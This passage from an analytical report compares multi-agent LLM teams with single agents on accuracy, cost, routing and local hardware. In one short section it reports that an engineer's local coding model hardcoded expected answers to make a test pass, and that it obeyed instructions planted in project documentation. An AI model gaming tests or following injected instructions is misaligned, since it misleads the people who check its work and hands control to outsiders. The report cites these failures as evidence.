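Tran and Kiela tested the prediction with four models on FRAMES and on MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts. The models received only the question and had no tools. In the main, sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers solved them in order, and another model wrote the answer. The other four designs used parallel subtasks, a debate, separate answers with a judge, or fixed roles such as a sceptic. Each team divided the same cap on thinking tokens among its members. The table shows percentage accuracy at a cap of 1,000 tokens.

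| Model | Questions | Single agent | Sequential team | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FRAMES | 25.2 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MuSiQue | 26.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | FRAMES | 44.8 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | MuSiQue | 40.7 | 32.0 | 33.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FRAMES | 55.1 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MuSiQue | 33.1 | 28.7 | 32.8 |
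| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FRAMES | 68.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 41.3 | 40.0 | 44.4 |

The single agent beat the sequential team in all eight rows and beat all five teams in seven of them. Its average score across the rows was the highest at every cap from 500 to 10,000 tokens, but its lead over the debating team shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000.

Systems with the same token cap can use very different numbers of tokens. With a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens on FRAMES, Qwen3 working alone stopped after 1,307 on average and scored 26.3%, while the team with fixed roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. The team used nearly four times as many thinking tokens and scored only 0.8 percentage points higher.

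Tran and Kiela conclude that with budgets above 100 tokens, a single agent was always the best system or statistically tied with the best. This is true only if the results include their second version of the single agent, which they instructed to weigh several interpretations before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 5,000 tokens, multi-agent debate scored 47.0%, the ordinary single agent 41.9% and the instructed one 45.5%.

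The teams did much better with a cap of 100 thinking tokens, but the budgets were not equal in practice because Google's interface treats the cap as a guide. On FRAMES, the sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents scored 65.4% with 281 thinking tokens reported by the interface, while the single agent scored 36.8% with 84.

High caps also made Gemini's token use hard to measure. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent on MuSiQue and a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, the interface reported 1,687, but only about 359 were visible, barely more than at a cap of 1,000. The sequential team produced about 977 visible tokens. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the difference between reported and visible tokens was hidden reasoning, so the Gemini results compare systems that were given equal budgets but may not have used equal computation. The results for Qwen3 and DeepSeek are more reliable,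 and the single agent's lead was larger there.

The two arrangements also failed differently. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only when working alone and 72 right only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, and so sometimes found an answer the single agent had missed. But it also strayed from the question, and in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team found the right answer and then discarded it.

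Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by damaging Qwen3's written reasoning before letting it answer. The single agent led 24.3% to 21.7% when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team led 22.5% to 20.0% when they replaced 70%. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences never put the team ahead. The reversal fits the theory, but random tokens in a model's own reasoning are a poor stand-in for long documents such as a file of contracts.

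A test in which a small model had to act gave a similar result. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model working alone with the same model working as a team of planner, executor and critic. Software improved the prompts for both arrangements, using the same total number of model calls for each. On 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, the team completed 103 and the single agent 101, but the team needed 32 calls per task instead of 18. The software left the planner's and critic's prompts empty because no wording it tried made those roles more useful. Wu and colleagues got better results from a 7B planner by training it, so better prompts alone may not be enough to make a planner useful.

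### Where coordination helped and where it hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks using tools. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The main experiment covered 260 combinations, with the same model filling every position within a team. The table gives average success in percent.

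| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (centralised) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 (decentralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 (decentralised) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 (hybrid) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
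| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 (independent) |

The centralised team, which most resembles the pipelines that NVIDIA proposes, gained 28 points on financial analysis and lost almost 29 on planning. The records of the runs show that the difference came from whether each agent had useful work to do. In finance, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their reports. In the planning task, which was set in Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the one doing the crafting had anything necessary to do.

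Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same maximum number of iterations and the same budget of reasoning tokens. But their centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and elsewhere they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If the teams did use more, their losses are stronger evidence against using teams, but part of their gain in finance may have come from the extra work.

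Their best-known figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused, rather than how many answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed, while centralised teams failed 53.7%. It is still plausible that independent teams amplify errors more, since their mistakes go straight into the final output, whereas a centralised team's orchestrator has a chance to catch them. Centralised teams also lost earlier facts less often. But once the statistical analysis included other measures of coordination, error amplification on its own no longer predicted success.

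The study also found a ceiling. When a single agent already solved more than about 45% of a benchmark, extra agents tended to lower the score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model that would produce a ceiling of this kind. Suppose that each round of discussion corrects a share *a* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. If agents are right with probability *p*, discussion helps only when

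*p* < *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If it corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the limit is 75% accuracy. A more accurate agent leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

The exact threshold of 45% is less certain. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each combination had only 20 tasks. On WorkBench, the single agent scored well above the threshold, but the decentralised team still did better. The evidence that adding agents does harm when a single agent is already strong also weakened when the analysis accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version published in 2026, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

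### Why the two studies differ

Tran and Kiela found small differences between teams and single agents, while Kim and colleagues found that teams did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. Differences between the tasks explain much of this gap in results. Tran and Kiela's agents all had the same question and no way to find new information, so their messages could mostly only repeat information or lose it. Kim and colleagues' agents could collect different evidence, which helped in finance, or interfere with each other, as in Minecraft.

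The studies also held different things equal. Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens. Kim and colleagues mainly controlled the number of iterations, which doesn't limit how much an agent reads or writes in each one.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, teams averaged 0.7 points below the single agent in 96 comparisons from Tran and Kiela, and 4.2 points below in 18 from Kim and colleagues. The 18 comparisons cover only SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so they leave out the large gain in finance.

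Tran and Kiela's sequential team is also barely a team under the audit's definitions, because each step only continues one line of reasoning. Across the other 48 comparisons, teams were 0.2 points ahead, although these include the 100-token runs, where teams did better. Their experiments are therefore better evidence against splitting one line of reasoning into messages than against teams in general.

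In 123 of the audit's comparisons, a team beat a single answer and was also compared with a vote over several answers. The team's advantage disappeared against the vote in 53 of them. In all eight studies that compared teams with voting or with a matched budget, teams did worse on average. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this is not a fair sample of published work.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be chance. However, all five copies gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after the debate, compared with 2.4% before it. A developer who treats agreement between small models as a sign of reliability would therefore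 be misled more often after a debate.

### When the models differ

Most of these experiments use copies of one model, whereas the pipelines in this report combine models with different skills and prices. The data processing inequality has little bearing on such a team because it applies to messages written from the shared context alone, and a message from GPT-5 also draws on what GPT-5 learned in training. Tran and Kiela's argument therefore doesn't rule out the large gains that ToolOrchestra's orchestrator got from calling larger models.

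Equal token budgets are also the wrong standard for models with different prices. If a small model costs 5% as much per token as a frontier model, a team of small models can use five times as many tokens for a quarter of the cost. A fair test would give both sides the same amount of money, or compare what they spend to reach the same accuracy. It would also give the single model a high output limit and good instructions, because a higher limit reduced the Conductor's lead over Gemini and better instructions reduced Delegent's savings.

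Kim and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus to test 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, from the same company or from different ones. Mixed teams with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points below teams made only of the strong model. For each company's models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Claude models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator also beat an all-strong team, 42% to 32%, but this did not happen with OpenAI's or Google's models.

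This favours ToolOrchestra's arrangement over one in which a large model plans and small ones do the work. It also conflicts with Żywot and colleagues' finding that larger workers hardly helped. Web research may need more capable workers than most GAIA questions do, but 13 teams on one benchmark are too little evidence to settle the question.

Combining different small models helps less than one might hope. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their mistakes overlapped less, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. Different skills help a team only if the system selects the right one at the right time, as the Avengers' software did.

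### When dividing the work should help

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success for a team in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, a largely critical study. They wrote 588 problems about investors, each with 30 days of share prices for many companies. The task was to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, and who could have done so first or last. Most of the prices were irrelevant, and each investor's result could be calculated separately.

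The researchers designed a team for this task. One agent turned the question into a fixed structure, others extracted the few prices each investor needed, and the rest did the calculations. Ordinary Python code ran the investors' cases in parallel and picked the winner. GPT-5 answered 57.0% of the problems correctly with a vote over five answers. As this team, it answered 96.5% correctly at a similar cost. The team gained almost 40 points even though the starting score was above Kim and colleagues' ceiling.

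The test was not entirely even, because code made the team's final comparison while the single agent had to reason it out. Humans also did much of the team's planning. Six systems that automatically design teams did far worse than the expert-designed team. Their largest significant gain on these problems was 6.6 points, at five times the cost, and on standard tests they mostly lost to voting while costing up to ten times as much. The benefit of the expert design also depended on the underlying model. The team raised the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1% but did not help GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes. Since GPT-OSS-120B gained only ten points, a team of much smaller models may gain little from the same design.

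Work that can be done in parallel is thus one good reason to use a team. Most of the 200 invoices can be checked independently. The amended contract is an exception, so someone has to add up the annual volume before handing out the cases. Work with many dependencies is poorly suited to being divided. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

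An overfull context is another reason to use a team, but only if the material is too much for one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B different parts of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The debaters rarely shared all the evidence that only they had been given. Splitting a short contract among several small models could cause the same problem.

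Checkable outputs help teams because a check can stop agents from changing right answers to wrong ones. In the example with a limit of 75%, suppose a test blocks nine out of ten harmful changes and lets every correction through. The share of right answers spoiled falls from 10% to 1%, and discussion then helps agents that are right up to about 97% of the time. A single agent could use the same test on its own attempts, so a fair comparison has to give the test to both the team and the single agent.

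## What working deployments show about use and cost

Developers of working agents mostly rely on frontier models and give smaller models a limited part of the job. Many combine several models, but few train specialists as Belcak and colleagues recommend. Moving calls to a small model can still save money, although the saving depends more on how much input text those calls contain than on the number of calls.

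### What agent builders choose

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews conducted between April and November 2025 with the teams behind 20 agents that had real users. It also draws on a survey in which 86 respondents had an agent in production or in a pilot.

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. The teams had tested the most powerful models they could get and kept the ones that worked best. They could afford to because the models cost very little compared with the time their agents saved people such as doctors and senior engineers. Such a team has little reason to replace its frontier model with a small one, even if that would cut the bill by 90%.

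Most of these agents looked like good candidates for small models. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had laid out the steps in advance, and the argument for using only small models is strongest for agents of this kind. Yet 14 teams did no fine-tuning. Five trained models on examples, and four of those five also kept general models they had not trained.

Using several models was more common. Half of the 20 teams did so, as did 59% of the survey's respondents, although only 22 people answered that question. Saving money was only one reason. Some teams needed a separate model for speech, and others paired a chemistry model with a general one. One team kept an old model running because a newer one would have broken its workflow. A system with several models is therefore not necessarily the kind of pipeline NVIDIA has in mind.

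The interviewers started with their own contacts at large technology companies, and most of the teams were in the Americas, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. Small models have also improved since the study ended.

### What usage records show

The routing service OpenRouter gives developers one connection to hundreds of models, so its records show which ones they choose when switching is easy. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from the service. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share over the year, while larger ones gained.

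The apparent decline on OpenRouter is weak evidence that developers are giving up on small models. People often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count the use, and Aubakirova and colleagues warn that total use may have grown. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, also questions the decline. More than half of the open-weight tokens went to role-play and similar creative uses, which have little to do with agents. Counting tokens may also understate how often developers call small models, because a request to classify a message is far shorter than one that contains a whole code base.

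In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from the first week of June 2026. Copilot used at least 27 models, and the three most popular handled 53% of calls. Microsoft withheld the models' names and sizes, so the records don't show how much work went to small models.

Copilot rarely mixed models within a task. It kept the same model from the user's message until the agent finished responding, and even simultaneous calls nearly always went to one model. Sessions usually changed models because of an error or a usage limit, not the difficulty of the next step. Delegent's experiments suggest that Copilot could save money by giving some work to a cheaper model. About 30% of Copilot's turns consisted mainly of long searches through code, which is the kind of work that Delegent gave to a smaller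 model with little loss of quality.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. A frontier model that became available during the study accounted for 45% of all tokens within two weeks. In weeks when engineers used only the new model, they used about 45% more tokens than in weeks without it, for the same number of code changes. They chose when to use it, so they may have saved it for harder work.

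Cost matters more to companies that use agents heavily than to the teams in Pan's study. Uber, for example, spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

### OpenAI's router

OpenAI tried routing on a very large scale in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. A router in ChatGPT chose a model for each question, so users no longer had to decide between a quick answer and a slower one with more reasoning.

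Many users disliked it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI responded by restoring the older GPT-4o for some paying customers, fixing faulty routing and raising usage limits. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of an AI sales software company, told the magazine that routing feels like magic when it works and broken when it doesn't.

After releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its $5 subscription. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to request more reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the change to users' expectation that faster is better, which is often wrong for AI.

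The reversal is a warning about routing in consumer products, where people notice when answer quality changes from one question to the next. It applies less to agents, whose users mainly see the finished work, and OpenAI has since returned to routing for them. In November 2026, it said that its ChatGPT Dots agents would choose a model for each task and could combine several (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*). Both models Sood names, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, are OpenAI's own, so Dots won't show whether outside specialists can do the work.

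### Three teams that moved work to smaller models

Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have done something like the conversion NVIDIA proposes, and so has an engineer who published an account of his own system.

One team's agent maintains computer infrastructure. It handles so much work that a hosted model would have cost too much, so the team fine-tuned an open-weight model and ran it on processors the company already owned. Conditions were unusually favourable because, besides the high volume and existing hardware, the team had automatic tests that could catch bad changes before they reached the working system.

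The other team's agent helps software engineers investigate incidents. It sends simple subtasks to smaller models and complicated reasoning to a powerful one. A mistake does limited damage, because the agent only writes reports for engineers to review and can't change the system. Pan and colleagues kept both companies anonymous, so outsiders can't check the savings.

Nitish Mane, a software engineer at the streaming company Philo, has divided his own agent work among three kinds of model since August (Mane, 2026, *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*).

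| Model | Work |
|---|---|
| Frontier model, paid by the token | Planning, reviewing changes, deciding whether they are correct, writing the final summary |
| Rented open-weight model | Reading large code bases or incident records and condensing them |
| Local model on his desk | Making changes already described, writing tests, repeating a fix across many files |

Mane separates judgement from labour. Labour is carrying out something already specified, and a step is judgement if nobody can write a test for its result beforehand. In the invoice example, copying a total that must equal the sum of its lines is labour, while deciding whether the amendment applies is judgement.

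A local model with 27 billion parameters nearly matched a frontier model at making changes Mane had already described, but it was much worse at checking its own work. Mane set a task that was supposed to end in a failing test. In 10 of 13 set-ups, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected answer directly into the code. In another trial, the agent obeyed an instruction planted in a project's documentation 16 times out of 20.

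These failures explain why the frontier model was still used for the reviews. Mane also found that some steps seem routine but turn out to need judgment. For example, updating one file to match another may require deciding which of two values is right, and a cheap model may choose the wrong one without flagging any uncertainty.

The local model handled most of the tokens, but most of the spending still went to the two hosted models. Mane doesn't report the bills, the number of tasks or the quality of the work before the change. His system is a useful example of what to divide and how, but another company couldn't use it to estimate its own savings.

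All three accounts come from people who chose to describe systems that worked, and teams that abandoned a conversion have less reason to talk about it. Companies also tend to judge quality privately. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks, so a claim that a new system is "as good as before" may mean only that users didn't complain.

Without a control group, a company can misread even an accurate bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents four times on each of 500 software bugs. On average, the most expensive run on a bug used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. At JetBrains, among weeks in which engineers made similar numbers of code changes, the 90th percentile of token use was at least 39 times the 10th. A company that converts its agent in March and finds a lower bill in April may have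 had easier work or different people using it. A better test would randomly split the same month's requests evenly between the old and new versions.

### Why replacing most calls may save little

Most of the cost of running an agent comes from input, the text the model reads. Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached text was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of a coding task, from planning to final checks. Mane cites records from the company Vantage in which input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session.

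The Copilot records show why. The median call read 68,000 tokens and wrote 247. Most of the input was the agent's own history and the results of its tools, and about 63,000 tokens were already in the cache. At Fable 5.2's prices, a call of that size would cost about 7.2 cents:

| Part of the call | Tokens | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading cached text | 63,000 | 1.3 |
| Reading and storing new text | 5,000 | 5.0 |
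| Writing | 247 | 1.0 |

Input accounts for 86% of this total, close to Vantage's figure. But new text costs more than cached text here, because Anthropic gives a very large discount for rereading from Fable's cache.

That discount makes it harder for a cheap model to save money in the middle of a task. Suppose a small model charges one-twentieth of Fable's ordinary prices. The record isn't in its cache, so it must read all 68,000 tokens at the full rate of 40 cents per million. The call costs about 2.8 cents, which is 38% of Fable's cost instead of 5%. If the small model read only a 10,000-token extract, the call would cost about 0.45 cents, or 6% of Fable's cost.

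Returning to the original model can be expensive too. On the first call after Copilot's users changed models, 8% of the input was in the cache, compared with 55% when they sent a new message to the same model. A pipeline can avoid some of this expense by keeping the main record with one model and giving the others short, separate tasks, as Delegent does.

The share of calls that a developer replaces can therefore differ greatly from the share of money saved. If the replaced calls account for a share *s* of the bill, and the small model does the same work for a fraction *p* of the cost, the saving is

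*s*(1 − *p*)

NVIDIA's estimates that small models could take over 40% to 70% of an agent's calls don't show how much a company would save, because some calls cost more than others. Suppose 60% of an agent's calls are short and account for only 30% of its cost. Moving them to a model at one-twentieth of the price would save 28.5% (0.30 × 0.95), cutting a monthly bill of $10,000 to $7,150. Even if the small model were free, the bill would still be $7,000.

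The value of *p* has to include any extra work. If the small model needs four times as many tokens, *p* rises from 5% to 20% and the saving falls to 24%. If the large model then has to redo a tenth of the small model's work, the saving falls to 21%.

Weaker models can easily use more tokens than stronger ones. In Bai and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of the eight models and solved the fewest bugs. It used about 2 million more tokens on bugs that every model failed to fix than on those every model fixed, whereas GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Kimi-K2 is a large model, but a small one that keeps working on bugs it can't fix would have the same problem.

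A short extract saves money only if it contains what the next model needs. Agarwal and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

Checking adds another cost. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an analysis of ChatDev, a system in which several agents play roles in a software company. Code review used 59.4% of all tokens. Mane's remedy is to have the frontier model read only the change and its specification. If it has to read everything the local model read, the developer pays for the same reading again at the frontier model's higher price.

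### The cost of keeping specialists

A company pays for its own server even when the server is idle. Suppose a specialist costs one-twentieth as much per token as a frontier model when its server is always busy. If the server is busy only 10% of the time, each token costs ten times as much, or half the frontier price. The saving in the earlier example then falls from 28.5% to 15%, and it disappears if the server is busy only 5% of the time.

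For a small company, renting a server to run a small model can cost much more than using a general model. If an invoice takes 5,000 tokens to read and the extracted record takes 200 to write, Fable 5.2 would process 200 invoices for less than $10. Renting a server at $2 an hour would cost about $1,460 a month. The company would do better to run the small model on a computer it already owns or use a cheap hosted one. Several specialists can also share a server if they are LoRA adapters for the same base model, so the server sits idle less.

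Getting good performance from local hardware takes skill. Mane found that the same model on the same machine ran about ten times faster with one set of serving software and settings than with another. A company with a poor setup may wrongly conclude that it needs a bigger server or a better model.

Each specialist also needs maintenance. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed. Prompts and tests also depend on how a particular model behaves. A developer with ten specialists has ten sets of prompts and tests to maintain, and a change to one specialist can affect the models that use its output.

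Retraining requires human work as well as a few hours of computing. If a supplier introduces a new kind of discount, someone has to collect correct examples of it before retraining and check afterwards that the model still handles the old invoices. For the same change, a general agent may need only a new sentence in its instructions.

Mane warns that a local model can get slightly worse after an update, heavier compression or a move to longer inputs without producing any error message, and that the only sign may be reviewers sending back more of its work. He recommends recording how much of each model's output people accept without changes, which for a company with several specialist models means keeping a separate record for each.

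Falling prices for large models can also undo a conversion's savings. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that models trained to reason went from costing 83 times as much as other models to about half as much within two quarters, mainly because of competition from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. If the price of the frontier model in the earlier example halved, the specialist would save $1,350 a month instead of $2,850. The company would still have to maintain the specialist and might not have recovered the cost of training it.

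An answer can cost more even when the price per token falls. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about circuit design. The cost of a fully correct answer to any given question has risen since before 2026, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. But cheaper models can now answer questions that once required expensive ones, so the cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply. Models now answer almost two-thirds of the questions reliably for about a cent each.

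These are single questions, not agent tasks, but the same trend would help any company that can separate its easy work from its hard work. It also creates competition for specialist models, because a company can often save money by moving its easy calls from a frontier model to a newer, cheaper general model, without collecting training examples or running a server.

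## Who can run capable agents without a frontier developer

Making agents cheaper doesn't necessarily let more people run capable ones. The two kinds of team contribute differently to capability diffusion, which is the spread of an ability from the few developers who first have it to many other people and organisations. Someone who has downloaded a team made up only of small models can keep running it whatever its makers later decide, but it can do only what small models can do. A mixed team can do much more, but its owner needs continued access to the large model, which the frontier developer or the government that regulates it could cut off.

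### How far open models trail the frontier

The best open-weight models are several months behind the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines results from many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months, so the four-month estimate may understate the gap.

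The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026 and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

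Two government bodies have tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found it 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be right, because frontier models can improve significantly in a few months.

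Few people could run the largest of these models themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes, the combined memory of 44 top gaming graphics cards. A company can avoid relying on any single developer by renting enough hardware or paying one of several firms to host such a model, but someone with one computer needs a much smaller model.

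In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

That estimate is more than a year old, but the institute's index allows a rough update. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. The frontier had passed that level with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, about ten months earlier. Given the uncertainty in the Qwen score, the gap could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 14 months, but the central figure falls within the earlier estimate's range.

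These models are still three or four times the size of a small model as defined here. The best model of about 8 billion parameters in Epoch AI's 2025 data scored about 62% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate science test. o1-mini had reached that level about six months earlier. Small models are much further behind the frontier on agent tasks that require planning and searching. On GAIA, the 8B team that Żywot and colleagues tested in 2026 scored far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

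### What fits on one graphics card

Memory is seldom what stops someone from running a small-only team. A model with *N* billion parameters stored at *b* bits each takes up

*Nb*/8

gigabytes. An orchestrator and three specialists with 8 billion parameters each need 64 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 16 at 4 bits, half the memory of an RTX 5090.

The rest of the card has to hold the text the models are working on. For each token, a model stores numbers called keys and values in every layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token in each. At 2 bytes per number, that is 2 × 36 × 1,024 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token, or about 4.7 gigabytes for a record of 32,000 tokens. If all four models held a record that long, the team would need about 35 gigabytes in total and would no longer fit on the card. If the orchestrator kept the full record and gave each specialist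 an extract of 8,000 tokens, the team would need about 24 gigabytes.

Adapters save far more memory. LoRA adds two thin matrices beside each of the base model's large ones. For a matrix with *a* rows and *b* columns, an adapter of rank *r* adds *r*(*a* + *b*) parameters, so a rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds 131,072 parameters to the matrix's 16.8 million. Across all the main matrices of Qwen3-8B, a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million parameters and takes up 87 megabytes at 16 bits. The table compares the memory needed for the models alone, in gigabytes. The adapters are always stored at 16 bits.

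| Set-up | Base models at 16 bits | Base models at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One 8B model | 16 | 4 |
| 8B orchestrator and three separate 8B specialists | 64 | 16 |
| 8B orchestrator and ten separate 8B specialists | 176 | 44 |
| One 8B base with eleven adapters | 17 | 5 |
| One 35B model | 70 | 17.5 |

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could therefore hold an orchestrator and ten specialists that share one base model, and still have room for their text. The drawback is that all eleven share that model's limits. An adapter can teach it a form or a set of commands, but if the base model can't work out how an amendment changes a contract, a different adapter probably won't help much.

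### Does dividing the work shorten the lag?

The 35-billion-parameter model uses almost the same memory as four separate 8-billion-parameter ones, so the owner of a gaming card must choose between one better model and a team of smaller ones. The 8B team that matched a 32B agent on GAIA could run in about a quarter of the memory, because its orchestrator and workers could share one copy of the model. That would help someone with an old laptop, although a single 8B agent with the same tools did almost as well.

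Better single models have brought much larger improvements. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on GPQA Diamond among models of about 32 billion parameters rose from 47% in September 2024 to 74% in July 2025, a gain of 27 points in ten months. On the same test, the 8B team scored 8.6 points higher than its model did alone without tools. On τ²-Bench, Qwen3.5 4B scored 75%, while the older and larger Qwen3-8B scored 41% in the ToolOrchestra experiments. The test set-ups differed, but probably not by enough to explain the 34-point gap.

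Frontier models can also use good orchestration. If a way of dividing work raises the scores of small and frontier models alike, small models lag by about as much as before. The strongest example in favor of composition is Wu and colleagues' web team, which nearly closed the gap between a 7B model and GPT-4o even though GPT-4o improved too. On GAIA, though, Gemini 3 Flash gained 31 points from AOrchestra's design, far more than small models have gained from orchestration. Most of the recent improvement in what ordinary computers can run has come from better small models, and teams mainly get somewhat more out of those models.

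### Distillation moves skill into small models

Some of the improvement in small models comes from larger ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published smaller models that it had trained on the outputs of R1, its large reasoning model. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own model of that size. DeepSeek later did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 61%. Anyone can download these models, so a skill that first appeared in a system too large for a home computer became available on laptops within months.

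Narrow skills are cheap to copy. Suppose a company uses Fable 5.2 to turn 10,000 invoices into records as training examples for a specialist model. If Fable reads 5,000 tokens and writes 200 for each example, the total cost would be about $480. Once the company has trained the specialist, that part of its work would no longer depend on Fable's price or availability.

Long agent tasks are expensive to distill. Artificial Analysis measured $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, so 10,000 runs would cost about $265,000. Cheaper settings would reduce the bill, but the developer would also have to discard failed runs and would need runs varied enough to cover the unusual cases where planning matters most. Distillation therefore tends to spread the skills of worker models sooner than the skill of deciding what those models should do.

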